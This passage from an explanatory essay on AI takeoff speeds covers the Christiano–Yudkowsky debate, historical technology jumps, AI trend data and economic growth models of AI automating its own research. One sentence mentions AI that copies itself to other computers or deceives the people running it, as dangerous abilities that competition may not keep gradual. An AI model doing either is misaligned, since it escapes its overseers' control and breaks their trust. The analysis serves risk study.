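The delayed neutrons may be the most useful part of the comparison. Slow steps such as building chip factories and completing long training runs could limit the speed of AI progress, as delayed neutrons limited the speed of the pile's chain reaction, but only if faster kinds of improvement cannot sustain growth by themselves. If better software alone can keep producing still better software at an undiminished rate, the slow steps no longer limit the speed of progress. Some recent models of AI research center on a threshold of this kind.

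AI is probably closest to the physics of early 1939. Researchers have a plausible mechanism, AI that improves AI, so they know more than Rutherford did in 1933. They have no agreed value for the multiplication factor, and neither did physicists in early 1939. By April of that year, though, physicists had counted the neutrons that each fission releases, and Fermi's team later estimated the factor from experimental piles. A comparable experiment on AI would hold the chips and the human staff fixed, give the researchers a better AI, and record how much sooner the next improvement arrived. Forecasters could extrapolate from the result only if the speedup stayed about the same for the next AI.

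## Whether valuable technologies usually improve gradually

The atomic bomb appeared suddenly, but one example doesn't show how new technologies usually arrive. If most valuable ones arrived that way, a jump in AI would be unsurprising, but if the bomb was a rare exception, people who predict a hard takeoff need to explain why AI would be another. Christiano thinks it was an exception, for a reason that should apply to almost anything people will pay for.

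### A worse version usually comes first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. If it is also nearly as valuable, and many people are competing to build it, somebody will finish the worse version first. The better version then replaces something almost as good, so the improvement is small. He therefore expects someone to build weaker AI that can already transform the economy before anyone builds AI that far surpasses people.

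This depends heavily on the worse version being nearly as valuable as the better one. If a system is useless until its last component is added, its value can jump even though engineers make steady progress, as in the earlier example of an AI that nobody could use below a certain score.

Christiano thinks unfinished systems have nearly always had some value, and he calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He says he would be "pretty persuaded" of a sudden takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would be a sudden advance.

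The atomic bomb's power came in a sudden jump partly because nobody had a reason to build weak early versions. Less than a critical mass of uranium does not explode, and the plants that enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb cost about a billion dollars. But a great physical advantage doesn't always make the first version of a technology useful. The first lasers, in 1960, produced far more concentrated light than any earlier source but had few practical uses. Unlike the bomb, they were cheap enough for engineers to improve by trial and error over many years.

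### Thresholds

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky agreed that a worse version of a technology nearly always comes first. But he denied that having 95% of a technology must produce even 10% of its effect. His example is a car that can drive itself in 99% of road situations, which he considers almost worthless economically. Someone could build a city with fenced roads for such cars, but nobody does. He thinks AI self-improvement also has a threshold, like the nuclear chain reaction in Chicago.

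Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. That November, Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI (2021), published a second conversation, in which the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra joined them and helped narrow down the disagreement.

Christiano suggested asking how long a given AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. He thinks an AI that would need two hours comes years after one that would need two years, and he guesses that the time roughly halves every year. Suppose the first AI that could do it alone would need 16 years, and human researchers then produce a better one each year, needing eight years, then four, two and one. Waiting three years for the AI that needs two, or four years for the AI that needs one, would take five years in total instead of 16, and waiting longer would not be faster. On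 these assumptions, AI takes over the work from human researchers when it needs a year or two to finish, not when it needs two hours.

Cotra thought Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about the starting point. Some AIs could never do the task, however long they had. Yudkowsky doubted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do it even with a billion times longer to think. At some stage, then, the time an AI needs must fall from infinity to a finite number. Christiano expects that number to be large at first and to shrink over several years, while Yudkowsky expects it to be fairly small from the start. If the first AI that can do the task needs only a week, nobody will ever see one that needs years.

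Even Christiano's version can be very fast. In the fastest scenario he found plausible, AI's output doubles once a year until AI takes over the research, and then doubles in six months, then three months, and so on. These intervals add up to one year. This takeoff would be hard by the usual definition, although it contains no jump.

### Ideas that nobody else is pursuing

Yudkowsky also argued that a small group can succeed because everyone else has overlooked something. He pointed out that nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. His other examples include the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and surprised specialists in 2020.

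Christiano answered that such surprises mostly happen in small fields. When the possible profit is large, many people search for improvements, and the easy ones soon run out. The Wright brothers could surprise everyone partly because their aeroplane was worth so little at first. Making flying valuable took years of further work, and by then many firms were competing to improve aeroplanes.

They tested this on the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat one of the world's best players. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's next version was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Adjusting for faster hardware and inflated ratings reduced the lead to between seven and nine years, but he then settled on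 about ten. He had first estimated five or six, so the size of even a recent, well-documented jump was hard to agree on.

Christiano's explanation is that individual programmers and small teams had built the earlier programs, and DeepMind then put far more money and people into the problem. If that is right, jumps should become rarer as a field grows, because nobody can suddenly outspend an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

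Yudkowsky doubted that competition makes people look in the right place. Financial markets have far more participants than the chip industry, yet he thought they had reacted late to Covid and to the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, which he had read about weeks earlier. Investors who can overlook public news can also overlook an unpublished idea about AI.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in these discussions, objected that Yudkowsky's scenario requires two unusual events at once: AI starts speeding up its own development, and someone makes an exceptionally large algorithmic leap. If only one major advance in 20 involves such a leap, and the two events are unrelated, the chance that they coincide is about 5%. But Yudkowsky thinks they are connected, because he expects the leap to enable AI to improve itself.

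Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, questioned the use of base rates. He compared it to entering a bookshop and worrying that it won't have the book you want because most shops don't sell books. He thinks the history of ships and steam engines adds very little, because we already know that general intelligence let humans take over the world. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that we should start with base rates and adjust when we learn something specific. If we know only that Alice has a home, we should doubt that she keeps a fake skeleton in it, but we should reconsider if we learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Shah accepted that new physics was this kind of specific information about the atomic bomb, but he saw nothing comparable about AI. Byrnes's argument that researchers will find a new learning algorithm would be comparable, if Byrnes is right.

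### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a threshold comes from evolution. According to Alexander in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each multiplied the number of neurons by about four, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Alexander also writes that human evolution took about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared, and that the same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year.

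Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Simple changes could have made them much better at both, but those changes would not have helped a chimpanzee much in its own life. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes early. Alexander compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has no sales department. When the chief executive finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions, but most companies would have had a sales department from the start.

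Yudkowsky replied that evolution selected humans for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, not for building nuclear power stations, yet the resulting brain also worked for nuclear physics. He inferred that a fairly small change in design can add ability in many fields at once, whatever the designer was aiming for.

They also disagreed about when the important change happened. Christiano thinks chimpanzees were already exceptional, and that brains had been growing faster and faster among both primates and birds. Yudkowsky thinks this supports his own view, because if size alone were enough, large dinosaurs could have supported big brains long before. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument points to better brain design somewhere between dinosaurs and primates. It doesn't show a comparable change between chimpanzees and humans, which the analogy requires.

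Alexander came to think that the comparison deserves little weight. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's answer, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff and calls the arguments speculative. Christiano's answer is most convincing for abilities that customers pay for, since developers have a strong reason to train those directly. It is less convincing for abilities nobody has thought of training, because starting to train them late could still produce a large gain.

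### How often past technologies jumped

These arguments imply different patterns in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, mostly completed by 2020, examined 38 technological trends. It found ten events that put at least one measure more than 100 years ahead of its earlier trend, based on data the researchers considered good enough to trust.

| Event | What jumped |
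|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic |
| Later transatlantic cable, 1866 | The same |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic |
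| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span |
| First atomic bombs, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram |
| First intercontinental missile, 1958 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance |

The researchers found 53 other events with smaller or less certain jumps. About a third of the trends had at least one large jump. That is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain one. The forecaster Nuño Sempere surveyed technologies without selecting them in this way and estimated a rate of about 24%. Shah thought the figure for AI should be lower, perhaps 5%, before considering anything specific to AI.

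A technology is much more likely to make a large jump at some point in a long history than in any particular year. AI Impacts found that only about 1.4% of new data points in its trends were large jumps, but that these accounted for about 14% of all progress.

Several of the ten happened when a new method overtook an old one. The first aeroplane that could cross the Atlantic was much faster than any ship, but only because aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years before they had the range to cross. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane would hardly have beaten a fast liner even if it could have made the crossing. In other cases somebody decided to build something enormous. The *Great Eastern*, for example, lost money as a passenger ship, and nobody built a longer ship for about 40 years.

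Most of the jumps were in what AI Impacts calls features, such as size or speed, rather than in anything close to overall value. The Paris Gun fired shells about 40 kilometres high, but it had little military effect. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable carried messages far faster than any ship, but it failed after about three weeks. The atomic bomb was a jump in explosive power per kilogram, but not clearly in explosive power per dollar. The list of jumps is much shorter if we count only measures that customers or armies would pay to improve.

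This supports Christiano's argument, which is about value, but it is weaker evidence about danger. Few customers want an AI that can copy itself to other computers or deceive the people running it, so competition would not necessarily make those abilities improve gradually.

Counting in years also makes slow and fast technologies hard to compare. For explosives, one doubling would have counted as a 600-year jump. If a quantity doubles every six months, a three-year jump multiplies it by 64, so AI could change enormously without coming near the 100-year mark.

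### How well past costs predict later costs

Another way to test for gradual progress is hindcasting, in which researchers take the data up to some earlier year, forecast what came next, and compare the forecast with what happened. *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) did this thousands of times with the costs of 66 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, transistors and DNA sequencing.

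They modeled each technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random surprise. The effect of each surprise is permanent, so if a breakthrough makes solar panels unusually cheap this year, the forecast for every later year starts from the new, lower price. A forecaster who instead drew a straight line through the data would expect prices to return to it.

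In the simplest version, the typical size of the forecast error is

K · √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly surprise, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. Inside the root, τ comes from new surprises, which add up over time, and τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year.

Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of about 10% a year for solar panels, with yearly surprises of about 15%. The table uses those numbers in the formula for a panel that costs $100 today. An error factor of 1.6 means the actual cost could easily be as high as the forecast multiplied by 1.6, or as low as the forecast divided by 1.6.

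| Years ahead | Forecast cost | Typical error factor with 5 past changes | Typical error factor with 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | $61 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | $37 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | $14 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Most single technologies have too little data to test such a formula. Farmer and Lafond therefore pooled the errors from all the technologies, after dividing each error by its technology's volatility. The pooled errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the theory predicts, especially when they assumed that part of one year's surprise carries over into the next, which makes the predicted errors larger at long range. The result supports extrapolating costs if the forecaster also gives a range that widens with time.

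But the sample favours technologies that survived, because people collect decades of prices only for products that remain on the market. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 of the 66 technologies in their main test because these showed no clear improvement. A forecaster who applied the typical rate of improvement to an untried technology would therefore probably overestimate how fast it will improve.

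The sample could also hide sudden jumps. A cost series usually begins when the product goes on sale, so it omits the step from nothing to a first working version. A new technology that replaces an old one usually starts a separate series. For example, a long record of TNT prices would contain no sign of the atomic bomb. The hindcasts are therefore good evidence about how an established technology improves, but weak evidence about when something will replace it.

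### Breaks in AI's own trends

Some AI trends are now long enough to test in the same way. The research organisation METR estimates an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the system completes successfully half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year at the slower rate and 17-fold at the faster rate.

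Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It rose about 15 points a year after that date, which implies about eight points a year before it.

Both results show a change in the rate of progress, not a discontinuity. Two years of doubling every 89 days produce as much progress as 4.4 years at the older rate, which puts AI about 2.4 years ahead of the old trend. It got there through a series of models, not in one step. Christiano's argument allows for this kind of acceleration, but the changes are evidence against assuming that the old rate must continue.

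A break can also appear by chance, especially in a noisy series. If AI's yearly gains varied as much relative to their average as the price changes of solar panels, and we had five years of earlier data, progress would run at twice its old rate for two years about one time in five. If the gains varied only a third as much, this would happen less than one time in a hundred. Choosing the date of the break after seeing the data makes a false alarm more likely. Finding a similar change in two measures makes one less likely, although the two measures here are not fully independent because they cover many of the same models.

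A break in the trend also doesn't show what caused it. Epoch notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. This resembles Christiano's explanation of the human case, in which progress is fast once the process starts selecting directly for a useful ability. Higher spending and AI tools that help researchers could also have contributed. Of these causes, only the AI tools would be evidence of AI speeding up its own development. A one-time gain from a new training method might soon run out.

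Later data don't show a further acceleration. Epoch's data show a rise of about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, so the faster pace has continued. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) reports a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about 128 days, on METR's stricter measure, which requires success on 80% of tasks. That is close to the 131 days METR had found on its usual measure for the period since 2023. The 89-day figure may therefore be partly a result of its starting date.

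METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%. Even if the full 20% reduction applied to the newest models, the doubling time since 2024 would rise only from 89 days to about 93. A bigger problem is that the tests have become too easy. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR might therefore be unable to tell a jump from 16 hours to 100 apart from a small improvement.

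The ECI has no such ceiling yet, but its points have no natural unit. A steady gain of 14 points a year could correspond to steady exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI can do, or to faster growth, depending on how the two scales relate. A steady rise in the index therefore doesn't rule out growing effects on AI research.

### Forecasts made in 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky also made a few predictions that we can now check. Christiano expected coding assistants based on OpenAI's Codex, then new, to start at less than $10 million a year in revenue and double about once a year, reaching at most $160 million by 2025. In *Anthropic acquires Bun as Claude Code reaches $1B milestone* (2025), Anthropic reported that its coding assistant was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year six months after its public release. Yudkowsky can't claim much credit either, because he had said he would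 not be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. The market also existed before Anthropic's product, because programmers had been paying for weaker assistants since 2022.

Late in 2021 Christiano also gave an 8% probability, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced scores of 35 out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Someone who had thought the two men equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on this evidence. But the bet was about how soon AI would reach the standard, not whether it would get there in one jump. In July 2024 DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold standard.

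## Growth models of AI that does AI research

The AI trends measured so far come from years when people did most of the research. Economists can use growth models to study what happens when AI does the research instead. A few lines of algebra show that the basic model can produce a hard takeoff, a gradual slowdown or anything in between, depending on the size of two numbers.

### From Jones's equation to a threshold

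The calculation starts from Jones's 1995 equation:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

As before, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is their individual productivity, λ accounts for duplicated work, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A turns this into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. With β at 0.5, the rate halves each time A quadruples. Steady growth therefore requires more and more researchers. According to Ord, Jones suggested that better technology had provided them by supporting a larger population.

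Now suppose AI does all the research, and let A stand for algorithmic efficiency. If C is the amount of computation, the amount of AI labour is C · A, because algorithms that are twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting C · A in place of L gives:

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

A higher A now has two opposite effects. It adds researchers, which speeds up progress by a factor of A^λ, and it leaves only harder ideas, which slows progress by a factor of A^β. If λ is larger than β, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds chips or hires people. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling of A takes longer than the one before.

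Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times more efficient.

| λ − β | Each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% as long | 16 days | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 0.2 | 87% as long | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 0 | The same | 1 year | 10 years | Never |
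| −0.2 | 115% as long | 3.5 years | 20 years | Never |

Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee a hard takeoff. With λ − β at 0.2, a thousandfold gain takes nearly six years, and if software can't improve any further after that, the takeoff was never hard. But if the first doubling takes a month and λ − β is −0.2, the first five doublings take less than seven months. Progress slows throughout, yet the algorithms become 32 times more efficient before most governments could pass a law. The sign of λ − β determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the starting speed and the distance to any ceiling matter just as much for how long the world has to respond.

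More chips also speed up progress below the threshold. If λ is 0.5, β is 0.7 and computation doubles every year, efficiency eventually doubles about every five months. If human researchers did all the work instead and their number doubled every year, efficiency would eventually double about every 17 months.

In practice, AI will take over research gradually. If AI and human labour are interchangeable and AI supplies a fraction s of the total, the exponent on A becomes sλ − β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, progress starts to accelerate by itself only when AI supplies more than 71% of the research labour. This is one answer to Alexander's puzzle about when takeoff begins, though the date depends on exponents that nobody knows well.

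We can estimate λ/β from past data. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. So if efficiency has doubled four times while research inputs doubled three times, λ/β is about 1.33, which is above the threshold. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this inference as the conventional one. The inference requires good records of both efficiency and research inputs. It also assumes that AIs doing research will duplicate one another's work about as much as people do, which is the kind of assumption Yudkowsky used the Lucas critique to question.

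### Tasks that resist automation

The equation above assumes that AI can do every part of research equally well. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter first circulated in 2017 by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models an economy in which machines can do only some tasks. Charles Jones also wrote the 1995 equation.

In a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, workers do each task until someone automates it, and machines do it afterwards. If a third of income goes to the owners of machines and technology improves by 1% a year, income per person grows by 1.5% a year, because people invest some of the extra income in more machines. If automation raises the owners' share to two-thirds, growth doubles to 3%. But American firms automated many tasks during the twentieth century while growth and the owners' share stayed roughly constant, so the model was incomplete.

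Aghion and his co-authors also assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. A restaurant with one waiter can serve only so many meals, however many ovens it has. Tasks like the waiter's are "weak links" because the task in shortest supply limits total output. This leads to Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors that improve quickly become cheap and shrink as a share of the economy, as farming has, while spending shifts to essential work that is hard to improve.

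Growth can then stay steady despite a great deal of automation. If the elasticity is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output per person grows by about 2% a year in the long run. In the chapter's example, workers still earn around two-thirds of income when almost every task is automated, because the few tasks they have left limit total output. The same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates only part of the production of ideas.

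The model's inputs are the elasticity and the pace of automation, and the pace is its weak point. Aghion and colleagues choose it themselves and say that economists don't know enough to model it. If 10% of the remaining tasks were automated each year instead of 1%, long-run growth would be roughly 20%. The model shows that bottlenecks can restrain explosive growth, but someone who expects AI to take over tasks ten times faster than earlier machines did can use the same equations to forecast much faster growth.

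### How much a weak link can hold back

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. Suppose machines become infinitely good at a set of tasks that now account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The gain varies greatly with σ. Software is about 2% of the American economy. The second case assumes that AI takes over half of all paid labour, which is about a third of the economy.

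| σ | Infinite software (2%) | Infinite cognitive labour (33%) | Infinite output of all but 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% more output | 19% more output | 3.6 times the output |
| 0.5 | 2% more | 50% more | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 6% more | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, and at that value even an infinite supply of thinking makes the economy only 19% richer. But the calculation leaves the replaced workers idle. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would rise to about 48%, which is still far from an explosion.

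The formula also applies to research. If σ is 0.5, speeding up an automated 99% of research without limit makes research as a whole at most 100 times faster, the same limit as for the engineers who spend 1% of their time waiting. If σ is 0.3, the limit is only about seven times. This elasticity can therefore determine whether research has a hard takeoff or a large but manageable speed-up, and estimates for the whole economy may not hold inside an AI laboratory.

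Jones and Tonetti then model a feedback loop between automation and research. Ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They run this model with two sets of numbers. In the first, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in American private business since 1950. In the second, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry.

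With the first set, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had never sped up. With the second, growth is about 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. In the slower version, growth is almost the same for the first 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or must leave 3% of tasks to people, so we couldn't tell from growth figures which of these futures we were in.

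Growth in their model explodes if total feedback exceeds 1. The estimate is 0.95 for private business and about 2 for computers. Even the cautious figure of 0.95 is close to the threshold, and growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, compared with 9% if feedback were 0.9. The transition is so slow, though, that it would hardly affect anyone now alive.

I would not put much weight on the exact figures, since 

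the history of automation behind them comes from asking ChatGPT which of 150 tasks in each industry machines had taken over, and when. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement heroic. If automation really went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the gap of 3.6 points in private business could be as small as 0.1. The paper is also a preliminary draft. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, gives the fastest scenario as 13% growth by 2040, not 10%. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow.

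A bigger limitation for forecasting takeoff is that the model automates research and ordinary production together. It therefore excludes the way most people who expect a hard takeoff think it would begin, with an AI company automating its own research before anyone automates restaurants and hospitals.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes the weak-links argument without equations. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. Jones thinks growth may well accelerate, but that the large gains won't come until machines can do nearly everything. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) therefore expects modest effects in the medium term. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each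 other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI executives' forecasts to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks.

Jones also argues, partly in Yudkowsky's favor, that the weak links that delay the benefits of AI may bring its dangers forward, because breaking one link can stop the whole chain. Someone with an AI that is superhuman only at software could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI raises growth by much.

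### Computation as the driver

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built an influential early model in 2023 that starts from computation instead of the economy's past growth. Alexander's example of the coding assistants is based on this model. The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The user enters the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and the smaller amount needed for one that can do 20% of them. The model then calculates how quickly spending, better chips and better algorithms close the gap as AI does more of the research.

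Suppose automating all tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them. If effective compute grows threefold a year, going from 20% to 100% takes more than eight years. If help from AI raises that growth to twentyfold a year, it takes about three. Davidson's central estimate for this step was also about three years, which is too slow for a hard takeoff but far faster than the Industrial Revolution.

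The model's main weakness is its estimate of the gap's size, because nobody had observed either end of the gap. The model also assumes that increasing effective compute leads to full automation. If Byrnes is right that language models will never reach full automation, Davidson's estimate does not show how far away it is.

### Machines that pay for more machines

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI that can replace workers throughout the economy would make world output grow by 30% a year, doubling it about every two years and eight months. They give three separate reasons to expect growth this fast.

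If machines do all the work, including research, output is A · K^b, where A is productivity, K is the stock of machines and b is how strongly output depends on K. In Jones's notation, λ/β measures the returns to research, and growth explodes if λ/β + b is greater than 1. With fixed computation, λ/β alone would have to exceed 1. This condition is much weaker because extra output buys more machines. For the economy as a whole, λ/β seems to be only about a third. That is far too low for growth to explode with fixed computation, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if the stock of machines can grow, growth would explode with b as low as 0.68. If doubling the machines doubles output, b is 1, and any positive λ/β is enough.

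Even without new ideas, output could grow very fast if digital workers were cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that price, reinvesting 20% of output in digital workers and other machines would be enough for growth of 30% a year, if hardware wore out slowly. If each worker also needed a $100,000 robot, by the same formula people would have to reinvest about 83% of output. If equipment lost 30% of its value each year, the share needed with the $15,000 worker would double to 40%.

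The last reason is that a single large gain looks explosive if it arrives quickly. If automation raises output tenfold and then adds nothing more, output grows 33% a year if the gain takes eight years and 8% a year if it takes thirty. Even a model in which weak links strongly limit growth can therefore produce a short burst of rapid growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and a preference for goods made by people. They think most are unlikely to be decisive, often because the people who raise them never say how much growth would remain. Regulation is among the stronger objections, but governments would probably have to coordinate worldwide and for a long time to prevent explosive growth. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They acknowledge that their main weakness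 is applying growth models to conditions far outside those in which anyone has tested them. They also start from AI that can replace workers broadly, so they say less about the years in which it can replace only some.

A review by the economists Trammell and Korinek reaches a similar ranking. Machines that can fully produce more machines would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough by itself, so the more dependable route to fast growth needs factories, mines and power stations.

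### Linked research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model. Research in one field raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes in the model if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

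A simplified case with two fields shows why the links matter. Suppose AI does all the research on software and on chips, and λ/β is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips. If AI labour grows by 10% a year, software improves by 7% a year and chips by 5%. Better software and better chips both add AI labour, so its growth rises to about 12%, and the next round is faster still. Neither field could sustain this alone. If chips stopped improving, 10% growth in AI labour would lead to 7%, then to 4.9%, and progress would fade.

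Fields that are each below the threshold can therefore pass it together, and a forecaster who tests them separately will miss this. But the combined loop may be much slower than the software loop, because better chip designs add nothing until someone manufactures the chips.

In the paper's simulation, which is calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. In the two-field case, AI labour with a 5% share of chip research would add only 0.025 to software's 0.7, far too little to cause an explosion. A result like theirs must therefore come mostly from software or from the economic loop, so the estimate for software research matters most. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. With an elasticity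 of 0.5, cutting the human share of research from 10% to 5% doubles what the machines can achieve, and cutting it to 2.5% doubles it again. The six-year result is no more reliable than the simulation's assumption that AI will take over tasks at the required pace.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for building more chips. These are the research group's judgments, not outputs of a fitted model. Software is the loop least likely to sustain itself, but it could also run fastest because it needs no new factories. Someone could therefore be fairly confident that AI progress will accelerate and still think a hard takeoff less likely than not.

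### What is left to disagree about

In 2013 Yudkowsky asked each side to write down its return curves so that data could rule some out. Economists have now done much of this, and their equations do not assume gradual change. Yudkowsky's position corresponds roughly to λ well above β, a short first doubling and a distant ceiling. Hanson's view that a mind consists of thousands of separate parts fits a low elasticity between tasks and no single improvement that removes the bottlenecks. Neither man has accepted this translation, but it would let them argue about the same numbers.

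Growth economists' forecasts differ widely. The slower version of Jones and Tonetti's model reaches 2.5% growth in 2075, while Davidson and his colleagues' simulation reaches a singularity in six years. Both build on Jones's account of ideas getting harder to find. They differ on whether AI research can be automated before everything else, and on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. Both are economic models that depend on facts about machines, so it would be a mistake to call one the economic forecast and the other the technical one.

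The form of the equation matters as well as its parameters. Ord points out that a power of A isn't the only reasonable choice for the speed. If every AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of researchers rises, the speed might be A · log(A), and A would never reach infinity. If A starts at 2, it passes a million after three units of time and reaches about 27 million billion after four. With a speed of A^1.2, A does reach infinity, at time 4.35, but it is only about 690 after three units and 570,000 after four. The curve without a singularity is far ahead for most of the time before the other reaches infinity. Whether a model contains a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous its next few years would be. These formulas also don't include a generation time.

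In the simplest loop, A also leaves out gains in intelligence. Efficiency gains produce more AI researchers of the same quality, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that a real intelligence explosion remains to be modelled. He regards the simple model as roughly a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming smarter whenever that was more productive. Yudkowsky made nearly the same complaint about Hanson's copied brains. Adding intelligence to the equations would require a unit for it and an estimate of how much more research a smarter system does. Growth data don't provide that estimate, because the researchers who contributed to past growth were all human.

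## Technical facts that decide what the growth models predict

A growth model can predict a hard takeoff or a slowdown depending on a few technical facts about AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) base one of the faster forecasts on estimates of λ/β, the returns to research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI. They find that if AI did all the research and no other bottleneck emerged, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

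The possible bottlenecks include a shortage of chips for experiments, training runs that take months, and research tasks that AI can't do. Chan and colleagues found little direct evidence for most of these.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Suppose AI makes research labour a thousand times more plentiful while the number of chips stays the same. The extra researchers might make up for the shortage of chips by designing and choosing experiments more carefully. But if every idea needs its own large test, most of the researchers will be waiting for chips.

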